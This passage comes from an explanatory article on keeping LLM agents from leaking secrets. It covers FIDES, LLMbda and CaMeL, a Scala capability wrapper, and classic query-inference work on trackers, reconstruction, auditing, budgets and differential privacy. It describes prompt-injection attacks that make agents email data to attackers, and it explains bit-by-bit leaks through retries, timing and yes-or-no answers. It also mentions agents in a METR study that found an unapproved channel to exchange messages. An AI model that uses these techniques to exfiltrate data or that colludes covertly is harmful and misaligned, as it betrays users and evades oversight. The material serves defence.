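A stronger property, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for their agent loop, because once the agent had called any tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call one that might write something public. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also settle for the weaker property.

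### What the AgentDojo results cover

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker plants text to make the agent do something else. They assumed the attacker knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring had recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reviewing the runs by hand. The scoring can, for example, count a tool call as a success even if the policy blocked it.

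The result of zero depends on the labels, which mark as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but a shop has no list of future attacks, so it may leave a dangerous field marked as trusted.

They also measured how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking. These are the averages over the four environments, in per cent:

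| | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84 | 42 | 84 | 44 |
| FIDES | 61 | 50 | 78 | 61 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, with the checks on, FIDES completes 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, a model trained to reason at length. A developer whose agent has no protection yet would care more about the fall from 84% to 61%. Both models are now old, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that newer models might lose less.

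None of these figures measures the effect of the one-bit release separately. The tested version of FIDES did not use constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most of the tasks, and its policies made no exception for Booleans. In one printed example, the quarantined model answers `true` when asked whether a hotel's rating is above 4, and the agent then books a room, but only the instructions in the prompt restricted the answer to true or false. The lack of a separate test matters because the right next step depends on untrusted data in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. One-bit answers might let the agent complete many of these tasks, but they might also let some attacks through.

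### A stronger theorem and a leak through retries

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a theorem that does cover indirect flows. It applies to LLMbda, a small agent programming language based on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal model of computation. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. When a program makes a decision based on a secret, everything it computes as a result is also labelled secret. A check on outgoing mail would therefore block the fixed warning to the manufacturer.

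In this design, programmers create the quarantined model themselves, using the commands fork, which makes a temporary copy of the conversation, and clear, which empties it. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

A language model's output is partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two inputs that look the same to an observer who cannot see secrets, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of what that observer sees afterwards. Garby and colleagues call μ and ν compatible if a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome. By their theorem, the two are always compatible. The sums may be below 1 because some runs never finish. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of not finishing, then:

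```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  (p₀ + p₁) / 2
```

The left side measures how different the two inputs look to the observer, summed over all outcomes q. This difference is zero if both programs always finish, and at most 0.02 if each fails to finish 2% of the time. If a policy check stops a run, that run counts as unfinished, so an observer may learn something from whether a run finished.

This small allowance becomes a serious leak if the system tries again. Garby and colleagues found the problem in CaMeL, a well-known research system that builds on Willison's pattern. In CaMeL the privileged model writes a program in the language Python, and a monitor tracks labels while the program runs. If the program fails, an ordinary loop outside the monitor starts another attempt. Suppose a program makes a forbidden call only if the first bit of a secret account balance is 1. The monitor blocks the call,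 but the loop can detect that the run was stopped, which reveals the bit. The next attempt can test the second bit, and so on until the whole balance is out. CaMeL censors the error messages that pass between attempts, but without a formal guarantee. (It has other leaks, which a later section describes.)

The same could happen to refund_allowed. If the service failed only on certain customers' records, each failure would reveal something about the record to the caller, and most agents retry failed calls automatically. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, avoids this problem by writing and repairing its program on invented data. Only the finished program runs on the real data, so the retries cannot depend on anything secret.

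They also criticise the way FIDES releases Booleans. Anyone who examines a run afterwards cannot tell whether a Boolean that passed the policy was an intended release or a leak. LLMbda instead requires an explicit endorse command, which a reviewer can find in the code. In their example, the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category so it can be used as the subject line of a reply. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data never weakens the protection of secrets.

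Endorsed data may still be false. Garby and colleagues ran Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, and the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Randori had endorsed the contents, so the label checks allowed the payment. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate version of the task fail.

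The choice of tasks also explains much of the near-perfect score. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the agent's program would never contain the call the attacker needs, so only the other 47 seriously tested the label checks. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. The margin of error is around 19 percentage points for Randori and 27 for CaMeL.

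### A wrapper that the compiler checks

FIDES and LLMbda check labels while the agent runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do most of the checking before any code runs. Their agent writes its actions as programs in the language Scala 3. Secret data arrives in a wrapper called Classified, and the agent can work on it only through a method called map, which applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again. The function must be pure, meaning that it cannot write a file, send a message or have any other outside effect. For the shop, the code might look like this:

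```
val complaint: Classified[String] = readClassified("88213.txt")

complaint.map(text => text.contains("injury"))   // accepted
complaint.map(text => mail.send(text))           // rejected
```

The compiler, which translates the code for the computer, rejects the last line because the function uses mail. It can detect this because Scala's types record which capabilities a function holds. A capability is a program value that gives access to something such as a file or the network. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the human user sees the content on a separate channel. To answer a question that requires reading the text, the agent can send the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, whose reply is also wrapped.

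The accepted line produces a wrapped Boolean, which the agent cannot read either, so Classified is stricter than FIDES. This suits an agent that summarises confidential contracts into a confidential file, but the support agent has to know the answer to choose its next step. The developer would have to add to the trusted library a function that releases the Boolean. That function would be a narrow service like refund_allowed, and the developer would need to be just as careful about what it discloses.

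Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper in 131 trials with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. The trials included injections and users who asked for the secrets or posed as administrators. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in any trial. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven, including eight of the eleven trials in which the user was the attacker. The perfect score is unsurprising because they designed the test set around the property their system enforces. The agents' completion rates on ordinary tasks with the wrapper, 99% and 90%, are more informative.

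Their tests would not have caught every leak. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing and termination, and note that an agent could pass `map` a function that takes longer when the secret has a certain value. The agent could then measure the delay and learn one bit without opening the wrapper.

### What the proofs take for granted

The formal result for FIDES requires correct labels and a complete account of what each tool may read and write. It also assumes that the language model always gives the same output for the same input, although in real products the output usually varies. LLMbda allows for this randomness, but assumes that each response is an independent draw from fixed probabilities. Developers also have to label every data source and put a check before every sensitive action. Odersky and colleagues have to trust the compiler, their library, the software that runs the code and the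 second model. The basic type system they use has computer-checked proofs, but they have not yet proved that the restricted version of Scala their agents write has the properties they need.

Garby and colleagues go furthest in connecting proof and program. They used Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer, to prove that the interpreter running their agents matches the mathematical description. The proof doesn't cover the network request to the language model or real tools. In their tests, the bank accounts were data inside the program. They acknowledge that assuming every data source is part of the program is a limitation. A shop's orders, for example, sit in a database that other software changes all the time.

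A proof about a model of a system applies to the deployed system only as far as the model is accurate. In the Agentforce attack described earlier, data leaked when the agent looked up a web address. If a developer modelled that tool as only fetching public pages, a valid proof could show that no secret ever reached a public destination, yet data would still leak through the address lookup. A proof also doesn't show that the installed version is the one somebody analysed, or that nobody has edited the workflow since.

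Connecting two protected agents can also break the guarantee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional data policies. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly kept the database text in variables. The coordinating agent's program then inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

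Peters-Gill and colleagues extended a benchmark to cover several agents. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, and none succeeded once instructions and data passed between agents through separate channels. The shop's call to forward_to_staff is safe as long as a person reads the complaint. If the safety team began using its own agent, the shop would need the same separation, because an agent that received the complaint as a request could follow any instructions the customer had written in it.

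## How much a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal

In all these designs, an agent can ask repeated yes-or-no questions about a hidden value, and the label checks do not count the answers. Suppose a bank gives the agent used by its loan staff a service called balance_at_least, which takes a customer and an amount x and returns "yes" if the customer's balance is at least x and "no" otherwise. Balances are whole numbers of euros from 0 to 1,048,575. The service never returns the balance itself, but an employee who has no right to see balances, or an outsider who has planted instructions in a loan application, may be able to make the agent call the service repeatedly.

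### Counting the outcomes

One yes-or-no answer has two possible outcomes, two answers have four, and k answers have 2ᵏ. This holds even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, because each new answer is still either yes or no. If two balances would produce the same sequence of answers, the attacker cannot tell them apart. The answers therefore divide the possible balances into at most 2ᵏ groups, and the attacker learns which group contains the real one.

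A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A series of k answers has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes, so it reveals at most log₂(2ᵏ) = k bits on average. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith groups a program's secret inputs by the public output they produce. A program with only one possible output reveals nothing about the input, and one with a different output for every input reveals the input completely.

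The developer has to count every outcome the caller can distinguish. With three possible answers, refund_allowed can reveal up to log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, per call. If the caller can also receive an error message, there are four outcomes and the limit rises to 2 bits. A noticeable delay also adds an outcome, and attackers have used delays to search for hidden values on working systems, as a later section describes.

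### Searching for a balance

The bank's range contains 1,048,576 possible balances, which is 2²⁰. An attacker who can choose x starts in the middle and halves the range with every question. For a customer with 700,000 euros, the search begins like this:

```
balance at least...    answer    balances still possible
524,288                yes       524,288
786,432                no        262,144
655,360                yes       131,072
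720,896                no         65,536
688,128                yes        32,768
```

After 20 questions, only one possible balance is left. No method can guarantee finding the exact balance in 19, because 19 answers can form only 524,288 different sequences, half the number of possible balances. A wider range of possible values gives little extra protection, since a range a thousand times as wide takes only ten more questions.

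Now suppose the developer has fixed x at 500 in the service's code, because the loan staff only need to know whether a customer can pay a 500-euro deposit. The first answer reveals whether the balance is at least 500 euros. Asking nineteen more times gives the same answer, so the series still has only two possible outcomes.

This protection lasts only while the record stays the same. Someone who asks every morning will see when the balance rises above 500, which may reveal the customer's payday. The refund rule's threshold also moves forward every day, although the question's wording doesn't change, because the rule compares the delivery date with today's date. Anyone who asks daily will see "yes" turn into "no" and can work out the delivery date. This does no harm in the shop, because Marta Lindqvist already knows when her coat arrived, but a clinic's service that reported whether a patient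 had visited in the last 30 days would reveal the date of the visit in the same way.

In FIDES, an agent can do more than choose x, because the agent itself writes the question for the quarantined model. If the policy releases Booleans about secret text, the agent can ask about the text one character at a time. The shop's note on Marta, "Third refund this year. No goodwill credit.", has 43 characters. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character takes six yes-or-no questions, so the agent can reconstruct the note from about 260 Booleans, assuming the quarantined model answers correctly.

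The form of the question matters as much as the number. Had the bank offered only "Is the balance exactly x?", each "no" would have removed a single candidate. Smith draws this contrast between guessing a password and searching by comparison. A series of k password guesses sorts the possibilities into only k + 1 groups, while k well-chosen comparisons produce 2ᵏ. These are the numbers of questions that guarantee finding the value:

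| Hidden value | Possible values | "At least x?" | "Exactly x?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score from 0.00 to 1.00 | 101 | 7 | 100 |
| Delivery date in the past year | 365 | 9 | 364 |
| Last four digits of a card | 10,000 | 14 | 9,999 |
| Bank balance | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

A developer who needs to confirm a value the customer has typed in should therefore have the service check only for an exact match, not whether the value is too high or too low. This does little to protect the fraud score, which a program can find by trying every possible value. The same calculation applies to attacks on language models. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) found that the number of queries adaptive attackers needed was inversely proportional to the amount of information each reply leaked.

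### Average and worst case

The limit of one bit per answer is an average, and a single answer can reveal far more. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare answers are more informative than common ones. Take a medical condition that 1% of people have, and a service that answers whether a particular patient has it:

```
"yes":     log₂(1/0.01)                ≈ 6.6 bits
"no":      log₂(1/0.99)                ≈ 0.014 bits
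average:   0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits
```

The average is low because, for 99 patients in 100, the service gives the expected answer. For the remaining patient, it discloses the diagnosis. The gap between the average and what a "yes" reveals is even wider for the question "Is the balance exactly 700,000?", which reveals about 0.00002 bits on average. If the attacker guesses right, the "yes" reveals 20 bits and ends the search after one question.

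Smith objects to the usual averages for this reason. His argument, adapted to the bank, compares two services. Service A returns the full balance if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise returns "no". Service B always returns the remainder after dividing the balance by 8. If all balances are equally likely, A reveals about 2.7 bits on average and B reveals 3, so A looks slightly safer. But A reveals the exact balance of one customer in eight, while B's answer always leaves 131,072 possible balances. A real service behaves much like A if it usually returns one word but occasionally puts a whole record into an error message.

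Smith proposes measuring how much an answer helps an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. He calls the chance that the best guess is right the secret's vulnerability, V. The min-entropy of the secret is log₂(1/V), and min-entropy leakage is the amount by which the answer lowers it:

```
V(before) = the probability of the most likely value
V(after)  = the chance of a correct guess once the attacker
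            has the answer, averaged over the possible answers
leakage   = log₂( V(after) / V(before) )
```

Before any answer, the chance of guessing the balance is 1 in 1,048,576. Service A raises it to about 1 in 8, a leakage of 17 bits, while service B raises it to 1 in 131,072, a leakage of 3 bits. The new measure correctly ranks A as the more dangerous service, reversing the earlier ranking.

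By Smith's formula, the k-bit bound means that k yes-or-no answers multiply the average chance of a correct guess by at most 2ᵏ, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. Ten answers about the balance raise that chance from 1 in 1,048,576 to at most 1 in 1,024. An attacker who already knows a lot starts from a higher chance, so the same ten answers may be enough to determine the balance.

Min-entropy leakage is still an average, however, and it assumes a single guess. Smith acknowledges that one number cannot describe every threat. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, service A may be worse than its leakage figure indicates, because the attacker knows when he has the exact balance and can guess only in those cases. Leakage figures for single questions can also mislead about a series. When all values are equally likely, a threshold question with a well-chosen x and an exact-match question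 both leak 1 bit by this measure, but twenty threshold questions find the balance, while twenty exact-match questions almost never do.

The measure is even less informative about the diagnosis. Before the answer, an attacker who guesses that the patient is healthy is right 99% of the time. From the answer, he learns whether the patient has the condition, so he is then right every time. Yet the leakage is only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits.

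The diagnosis is a yes-or-no fact, so a one-bit limit allows the service to disclose all of it. The same is true of whether the shop has flagged a customer for fraud or whether an employee has resigned. A limit on bits protects a secret only if the secret is much larger than the limit. For a one-bit secret, the developer has to decide whether this caller should get any answer.

### Singling out one person from a group

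Answering only questions about groups does little to protect individuals, even if the developer sets a minimum group size. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed this long before AI agents existed. Statisticians already faced the problem because census offices and hospitals want to publish totals without exposing anyone.

Their example is a database of twelve employees at an invented university. A user can define a group by sex, department and position, and request the number of people in it or the sum of their salaries. The database refuses to answer about groups of fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, a user could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other eleven from the total for all twelve.

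The attacker wants the salary of a professor called Dodd and knows that she is the only woman among the computer science professors. A direct question about female computer science professors would cover one person, so the database would refuse it. He asks about two larger groups instead:

```
all women                                       5 people    $90,000
women who are not computer science professors   4 people    $75,000
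difference                                      1 person    $15,000
```

Both groups are large enough, and the difference between their totals is Dodd's salary. This subtraction is called differencing. The group of women without Dodd is called the tracker because it lets the attacker track down someone the database refuses to answer direct questions about.

This tracker works only for Dodd, and the attacker has to know enough about her to build it. Denning and colleagues went on to describe a general tracker, which is a single group that works for every target. In the university, the men will do. The attacker asks for the total salary of the men ($104,000) and of the women ($90,000), which together give the total for the whole university, $194,000. Then he adds the target to each side:

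```
men, plus female computer science professors      $119,000
women, plus female computer science professors     $90,000

sum    $209,000
minus the total for everyone                      $194,000

$15,000
```

The sum counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the overall total leaves her salary. If a database of n people answers queries only about groups of between m and n − m people, any group of between 2m and n − 2m people can serve as a general tracker. With 100,000 customers and a minimum group of ten, any group of between 20 and 99,980 would work. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still fail to secure the records.

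Reducing the sums to yes-or-no answers only lengthens the attack. If the attacker knows that no total exceeds $255,000 and that all salaries are whole thousands, he can find each total with eight questions of the form "Is it at least x?". He then needs 16 questions for the two totals in the first attack. The rule mentioned earlier, showing an average only if it covers at least ten people, does not help either. An attacker who has the averages for a group of eleven and for ten of its members can multiply each average by the size of its group and subtract to get the eleventh member's salary.

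Denning and colleagues assumed that nobody adds or deletes records during the attack. In a live database, such changes give the attacker another way to isolate one person's data by subtraction. If he requests a department's payroll total before and after one person leaves, the difference is her salary, provided nothing else has changed. He doesn't have to define a group that excludes her, so a reviewer who looked only at the wording of his questions would see the same harmless request made twice.

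### When the answers are slightly wrong

Differencing depends on exact totals, so a developer might add a small random error to every answer. Dinur and Nissim worked out how large the error has to be in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (2003). In their model, the database holds one bit for each of n people, such as whether a patient has a certain condition. The attacker can list any group of patients and ask how many have it. The database gives an answer within E of the true count.

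Suppose for the moment that the attacker can ask about every possible group. He then searches for an invented column of zeros and ones that matches every answer to within E. Such a column must exist, because the real one matches. One of the groups he asked about consists of all the patients without the condition, though he doesn't know which one. The true count for that group is 0, so the database's answer is at most E, and the invented column has at most 2E ones in that group, each of which is an error. By the same argument, the column is wrong about at most 2E of the patients who have the condition, so it has at most 4E errors in all. With 10,000 patients and an error of up to 10 in every answer, the attacker gets at least 9,960 patients right.

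Nobody can ask about all 2ⁿ groups, but Dinur and Nissim showed that far fewer are enough. If the error grows more slowly than √n, an attacker who asks about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups can compute almost the entire column in a reasonable time. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, but this is a guide rather than an exact boundary because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow. Choromanski and Malkin emphasise that the attack works for any errors that are small enough, so the developer cannot prevent it by choosing small errors more cleverly.

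An error of around 100 would matter little to a researcher estimating how common the condition is among 10,000 people, but it would make a count of the patients on one ward useless. Noise is therefore more suitable for statistics than for a support agent, which has to know whether one particular order qualifies.

The attack also needs extensive access. Each count among 10,000 patients has at most 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13.3 bits. By the bound derived above, the attacker needs at least 753 counts to recover 10,000 independent and equally likely bits, or at least 10,000 yes-or-no answers. The attacker must also be free to define arbitrary groups, which a service with a few fixed questions does not allow. Such a service may still expose one person to a tracker, which needs only a few questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* traces the definition of differential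 privacy, a method of adding noise covered in the next section, directly to Dinur and Nissim's discovery.

### A refusal is also an answer

A developer could instead keep a record of all questions and refuse any whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal protected data. In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes checking each new question before answering it from checking past answers together, which detects a breach only after it has happened. The program that checks new questions, called an auditor, can leak data through its refusals.

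If a clinic's service answered "no" for patients who do not have a certain infection and "I can't discuss that" for those who do, every caller would soon learn that a refusal means the patient is infected. The shop would make the same mistake if it sent customers to staff whenever their fraud score was above 0.7. A customer with a recent, inexpensive order who was sent to staff could guess that the shop had flagged her.

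The leak is harder to see when the auditor is trying to protect exact values. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, explain it with the maximum of a set of numbers. Let a, b and c be three people's secret values. The attacker asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor allows the answer, 9, because any of them could have that value. He then asks for the larger of a and b. The auditor looks at the real data and refuses only if the answer would reveal somebody's exact value:

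```
known so far:  max(a, b, c) = 9
new question:  max(a, b)

a or b is 9       the answer is 9          c could be anything up to 9    allow
a and b below 9   the answer is below 9    c must be 9                    refuse
```

The auditor refuses only in the second case, so an attacker who knows its rule can infer from the refusal that c is 9, the value the refusal was supposed to protect. CaMeL's blocked runs leaked a balance in a similar way.

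The remedy is for the auditor to decide whether to refuse from past questions and answers, without looking at the real data. It considers all the values that fit the answers so far and refuses if any of them would make the new answer disclose somebody's value. In the example, it would refuse to give max(a, b) even if a were 9 and the answer harmless, because a and b might both be below 9. The attacker has the same questions and answers, so he could have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it. Kenthapadi and colleagues call such an auditor simulatable because the attacker can simulate its decisions.

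An auditor that protects exact values can decide which sums to refuse without looking at the data. After giving a + b + c, it has to refuse a + b whatever the numbers are, because the attacker could subtract it from the first answer to get c. The attacker already knows this, so the refusal reveals nothing new.

To provide this protection, a simulatable auditor refuses many questions whose real answers would have been safe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes working out what each refusal reveals and accounting for it in later decisions. The auditor has to work this out before it refuses, because a single refusal revealed c in the example above.

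For a narrow service, the remedy can be much simpler. If the bank answers only five questions about the same customer, its refusal to answer a sixth depends only on how many the caller has asked, so it reveals nothing new about the balance. But if the bank stops only when the caller is getting close to the real figure, the caller can infer from the refusal that he is close.

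## Rules that limit what the answers add up to

The bank's limit of five questions about any one customer is a query budget, which limits how many questions a caller may ask about one subject or how much information it may get. A limit on the number of questions is easy to add to balance_at_least, but callers can easily get around it. Stricter rules either track what the caller could have worked out, which makes the service refuse more legitimate questions, or make the answers partly random, which makes some of them wrong.

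### Counting questions

The service needs a running total for each pair of caller and customer:

```
def balance_at_least(customer, x, session):
    if budget.spend(session.staff_id, customer) > 5:
        return "limit reached"
    return "yes" if accounts_db.balance(customer) >= x else "no"
```

The caller's identity comes from the login session, as in `refund_allowed`. The function `spend` adds one to the total and returns the new total in a single step, because an agent can send several calls at once. If the service read and updated the total separately, two calls could both pass as the fifth. The service also counts each call before it looks up the balance, so calls that end in an error are included in the total.

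A caller who halves the range with each of the five questions is left with 32,768 possible balances. Five such questions about a fraud score, which has only 101 possible values, leave at most four, so the developer has to set a separate budget for each field. Honest callers also lose some answers, such as a loan officer who tries six deposits with a customer and gets no answer for the sixth.

Keeping a separate total for each caller fails when callers cooperate. Four employees with five questions each have 20 between them, enough to find the exact balance. One employee who can start four agents, each with its own identity, can do the same alone. The developer can't assume that separate agents won't share their answers, since the OpenAI agents in METR's investigation found an unapproved way to exchange messages.

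The bank could instead keep one total per customer, no matter who asks. Then the first officer to ask five questions locks out all the others, and anyone could disrupt the bank's lending by asking pointless questions. An officer who is refused also learns that colleagues have been asking about this customer, which may be confidential.

Budgets that reset give weak protection to fixed values. A date of birth within the past hundred years takes 16 yes-or-no questions to find, so a budget of five a day protects it for three days. A budget that resets with every conversation is weaker still, because the caller can start a new conversation at once.

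In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) measured how much difference a lasting record makes. They studied language models that tutor school students in mathematics and are told not to give away homework answers. A student can get round this by asking for one step per session, or by asking for a full solution to a "practice" problem that is the homework with different numbers. For each student, their system keeps a ledger of the steps and methods the tutor has already shown. Before the tutor's reply is sent, code computes which steps the student could now derive. It withholds the reply if these include the final answer, or more than half of the steps the student has not yet demonstrated.

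One test compared this ledger with the same rule reset at the start of each session, using two small models, 60 problems and scripted students. With the reset, the practice trick worked on 58% of attempts against one tutor and on every attempt against the other, as often as with no protection. The lasting ledger cut this to 8% and 18%, and honest students still finished 98% of the problems. But for students who asked for one step per session, the ledger did no better than the resetting rule, which held leaks to 6% and 7%.

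In a simulation with longer problems and twelve sessions, the ledger reduced leaks through the step-by-step method only from 34% to 25%, largely because the simulated attackers could already do some of the steps. Cutting the allowance from half of the steps to a quarter reduced these leaks to 14%, but weaker honest students then finished 86% of problems instead of 94%. Muttineni and colleagues also acknowledge that a student with several accounts defeats the ledger. The test covers only short arithmetic problems from six templates, so its exact rates won't carry over to a bank, but it shows that a rule can look strict within each session and still miss an attack completely.

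### Tracking what the caller could know

The tutor's ledger tracks what a student can derive, which is a better measure of the risk than a count of replies. Belief tracking applies the same idea to a hidden value. For each caller, the service keeps the set of possible values that fit all the answers it has given so far. Before answering a new question, it works out which values would remain after a "yes" and after a "no", and refuses if either set would be too small.

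Suppose a service holds a customer's age, a whole number from 0 to 127, and has to leave every caller with at least 16 possible ages. The customer is 40, and the caller halves the range each time:

```
ages left    question        after "yes"   after "no"   result
0 to 127     64 or older?    64            64           "no"
0 to 63      32 or older?    32            32           "yes"
32 to 63     48 or older?    16            16           "no"
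32 to 47     40 or older?     8             8           refused
```

The service refuses the fourth question whatever the customer's age, because either answer would leave only eight possible ages. The caller could have predicted this, so the refusal reveals nothing, as with the simulatable auditors described earlier. From then on the service refuses every question that could tell this caller anything new, because any split of the 16 remaining ages leaves fewer than 16 in each part.

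The rule also refuses some questions that a count would allow. It refuses "Is she exactly 40?" as a first question because a "yes" would leave only one possible age. It allows "Is she 18 or older?" as a first question because a "no" would leave 18 ages, from 0 to 17. But it refuses "Is she 13 or older?" for every customer, including the one who is 40, because a "no" would leave only 13 ages. A website that has to keep out children under 13 could not use this service without lowering the minimum.

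*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) gives the longer account of this approach, which dates from 2011. The approach assigns a probability to each possible value and limits the caller's chance of guessing the secret. In the paper's example, Bob wants an advertiser to have at most a 20% chance of guessing his birthday. The advertiser asks whether it falls within the next seven days. A "yes" would leave seven possible dates, and so a chance of about 14%, which is within the limit. Bob's software therefore allows the question, and the answer is "no".

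The next day the advertiser sends the same question. The new seven-day window contains only one date the first answer did not rule out, so a "yes" would reveal Bob's birthday exactly, and the software has to refuse. A service that sends birthday offers would therefore stop working on its second day.

Mardziel and colleagues judge each question by its most revealing possible answer. The advertiser's first question looks much safer by the averaged measure from the previous section, because it raises the chance of a correct guess only to about 0.5%. They argue that a service needs the stricter measure to keep its refusals from leaking information.

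In *Anosy*, Guria, Vazou and colleagues (2022) built a system that enforces a minimum number of remaining possible values. In their main example, a restaurant chain asks whether a user is near each of its branches. Two answers can be enough to pinpoint her. On their map, where distance is the sum of horizontal and vertical distance, only the point (300, 200) is within 100 units of both (200, 200) and (400, 200).

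Keeping an exact list of possible locations soon becomes slow, so Anosy approximates the list with rectangles. The points within 100 units of a branch form a diamond of 20,201 locations, and the single rectangle that Anosy fits inside it covers only 6,837. The system therefore underestimates how many locations remain, so it may refuse too early but never too late. Machine-checked proofs show that the rectangles contain no location the answers have ruled out.

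In a test of Anosy, the user stood at a random point on a 400-by-400 map, the restaurant chain had 50 branches, and the answers had to leave more than 100 possible locations for the user. With one rectangle to describe the remaining area, Anosy answered at most seven questions before it refused. Ten rectangles described the area more closely, and the longest of 20 runs reached 14 answers. Anosy would therefore often have refused before a customer could get directions to the nearest branch.

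Anosy computes the rectangles when the developer compiles the program, which can take up to a minute for complicated questions but makes the later checks fast. It therefore covers only questions written in advance, which suits a narrow service but not a design such as FIDES, in which the agent writes its own questions for the quarantined model. The published code would also refuse an exact repeat of an earlier question, because the answer already ruled out would leave no candidates. A developer can avoid this by storing each answer and returning it when the question is repeated, as long as the underlying record has not changed.

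Belief tracking can fail badly when the caller has information that the service has not recorded. After the third question about the customer's age, the service has recorded 16 possible ages, from 32 to 47. If the caller has heard from a colleague that she celebrated a round birthday this year, only 40 fits, so the caller knows her exact age even though the service followed its rule at every step. The guarantee that Guria and colleagues prove assumes that the attacker starts with no more knowledge than the system has recorded.

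Mardziel and colleagues propose using sources such as census data to estimate what the caller already knows. Because any one estimate may be wrong, they suggest keeping several and answering only if the limit holds under every one. For callers who might cooperate, they suggest keeping one record per caller and another for all callers together, and refusing to answer if either would exceed the limit. Both measures lead to more refusals, and neither accounts for knowledge left out of the estimates, such as gossip the caller has heard.

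### Random answers

Differential privacy avoids guessing what the caller knows. It requires random noise in the answers, so that no single person's data has much influence on what the caller sees. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the service, including its random choices. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

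```
Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]
```

In differential privacy, the smaller ε is, the less an output can depend on one person's record. At ε = 1, changing that record can make any output at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. This limit doesn't depend on what the caller already knows, so it holds even if the caller has heard that someone just had a round birthday.

For a single yes-or-no fact, a service can satisfy the definition with randomised response, a technique that survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. The service gives the true answer with a fixed probability and the opposite answer otherwise:

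```
probability of the true answer  =  e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

ε = 0.1    52%
ε = 1      73%
ε = 4.6    99%
```

This gives some protection even to one-bit secrets, for which a service using belief tracking would have to refuse every question. For example, 1% of people have the medical condition from the previous section. An exact "yes" raises the caller's estimate of the chance that a particular patient has it from 1% to 100%. A "yes" from randomised response at ε = 1 raises it only to 2.7%, because most patients with a "yes" are healthy people whose answer the service reversed.

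The protection disappears if the service draws a new random answer each time. Suppose a caller asks the same question 25 times and takes the majority answer. If each answer has a 27% chance of being false, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, because at least 13 of the 25 answers would have to be false. Under the definition, the values of ε add up, so 25 independent answers at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 25, which is no practical protection.

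The service therefore has to draw the random answer once, store it and return it whenever anyone asks again. It must recognise the question in other forms too, because "Is the balance below 500?" reveals the same fact as "Is it at least 500?". Free choice of a threshold causes more trouble. A caller can ask whether the balance is at least 500, at least 501 and so on up to 524. Unless the balance lies in that narrow range, all 25 questions have the same true answer, and if the service draws separate noise for each, the caller can take the majority as before. Storing answers protects a short list of fixed questions. For anything more flexible, the service also needs a limit on the total ε it spends on each person. (A later section describes an attack on Diffix, a commercial product that reused its noise.)

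Noise works well for questions about populations because the errors largely cancel out. Suppose 30% of a clinic's 10,000 patients smoke, and the clinic releases one randomised answer per patient at ε = 1. About 41% of the answers will be "yes". A researcher who knows the method can estimate the true share from this, usually to within two percentage points, without learning much about any one patient.

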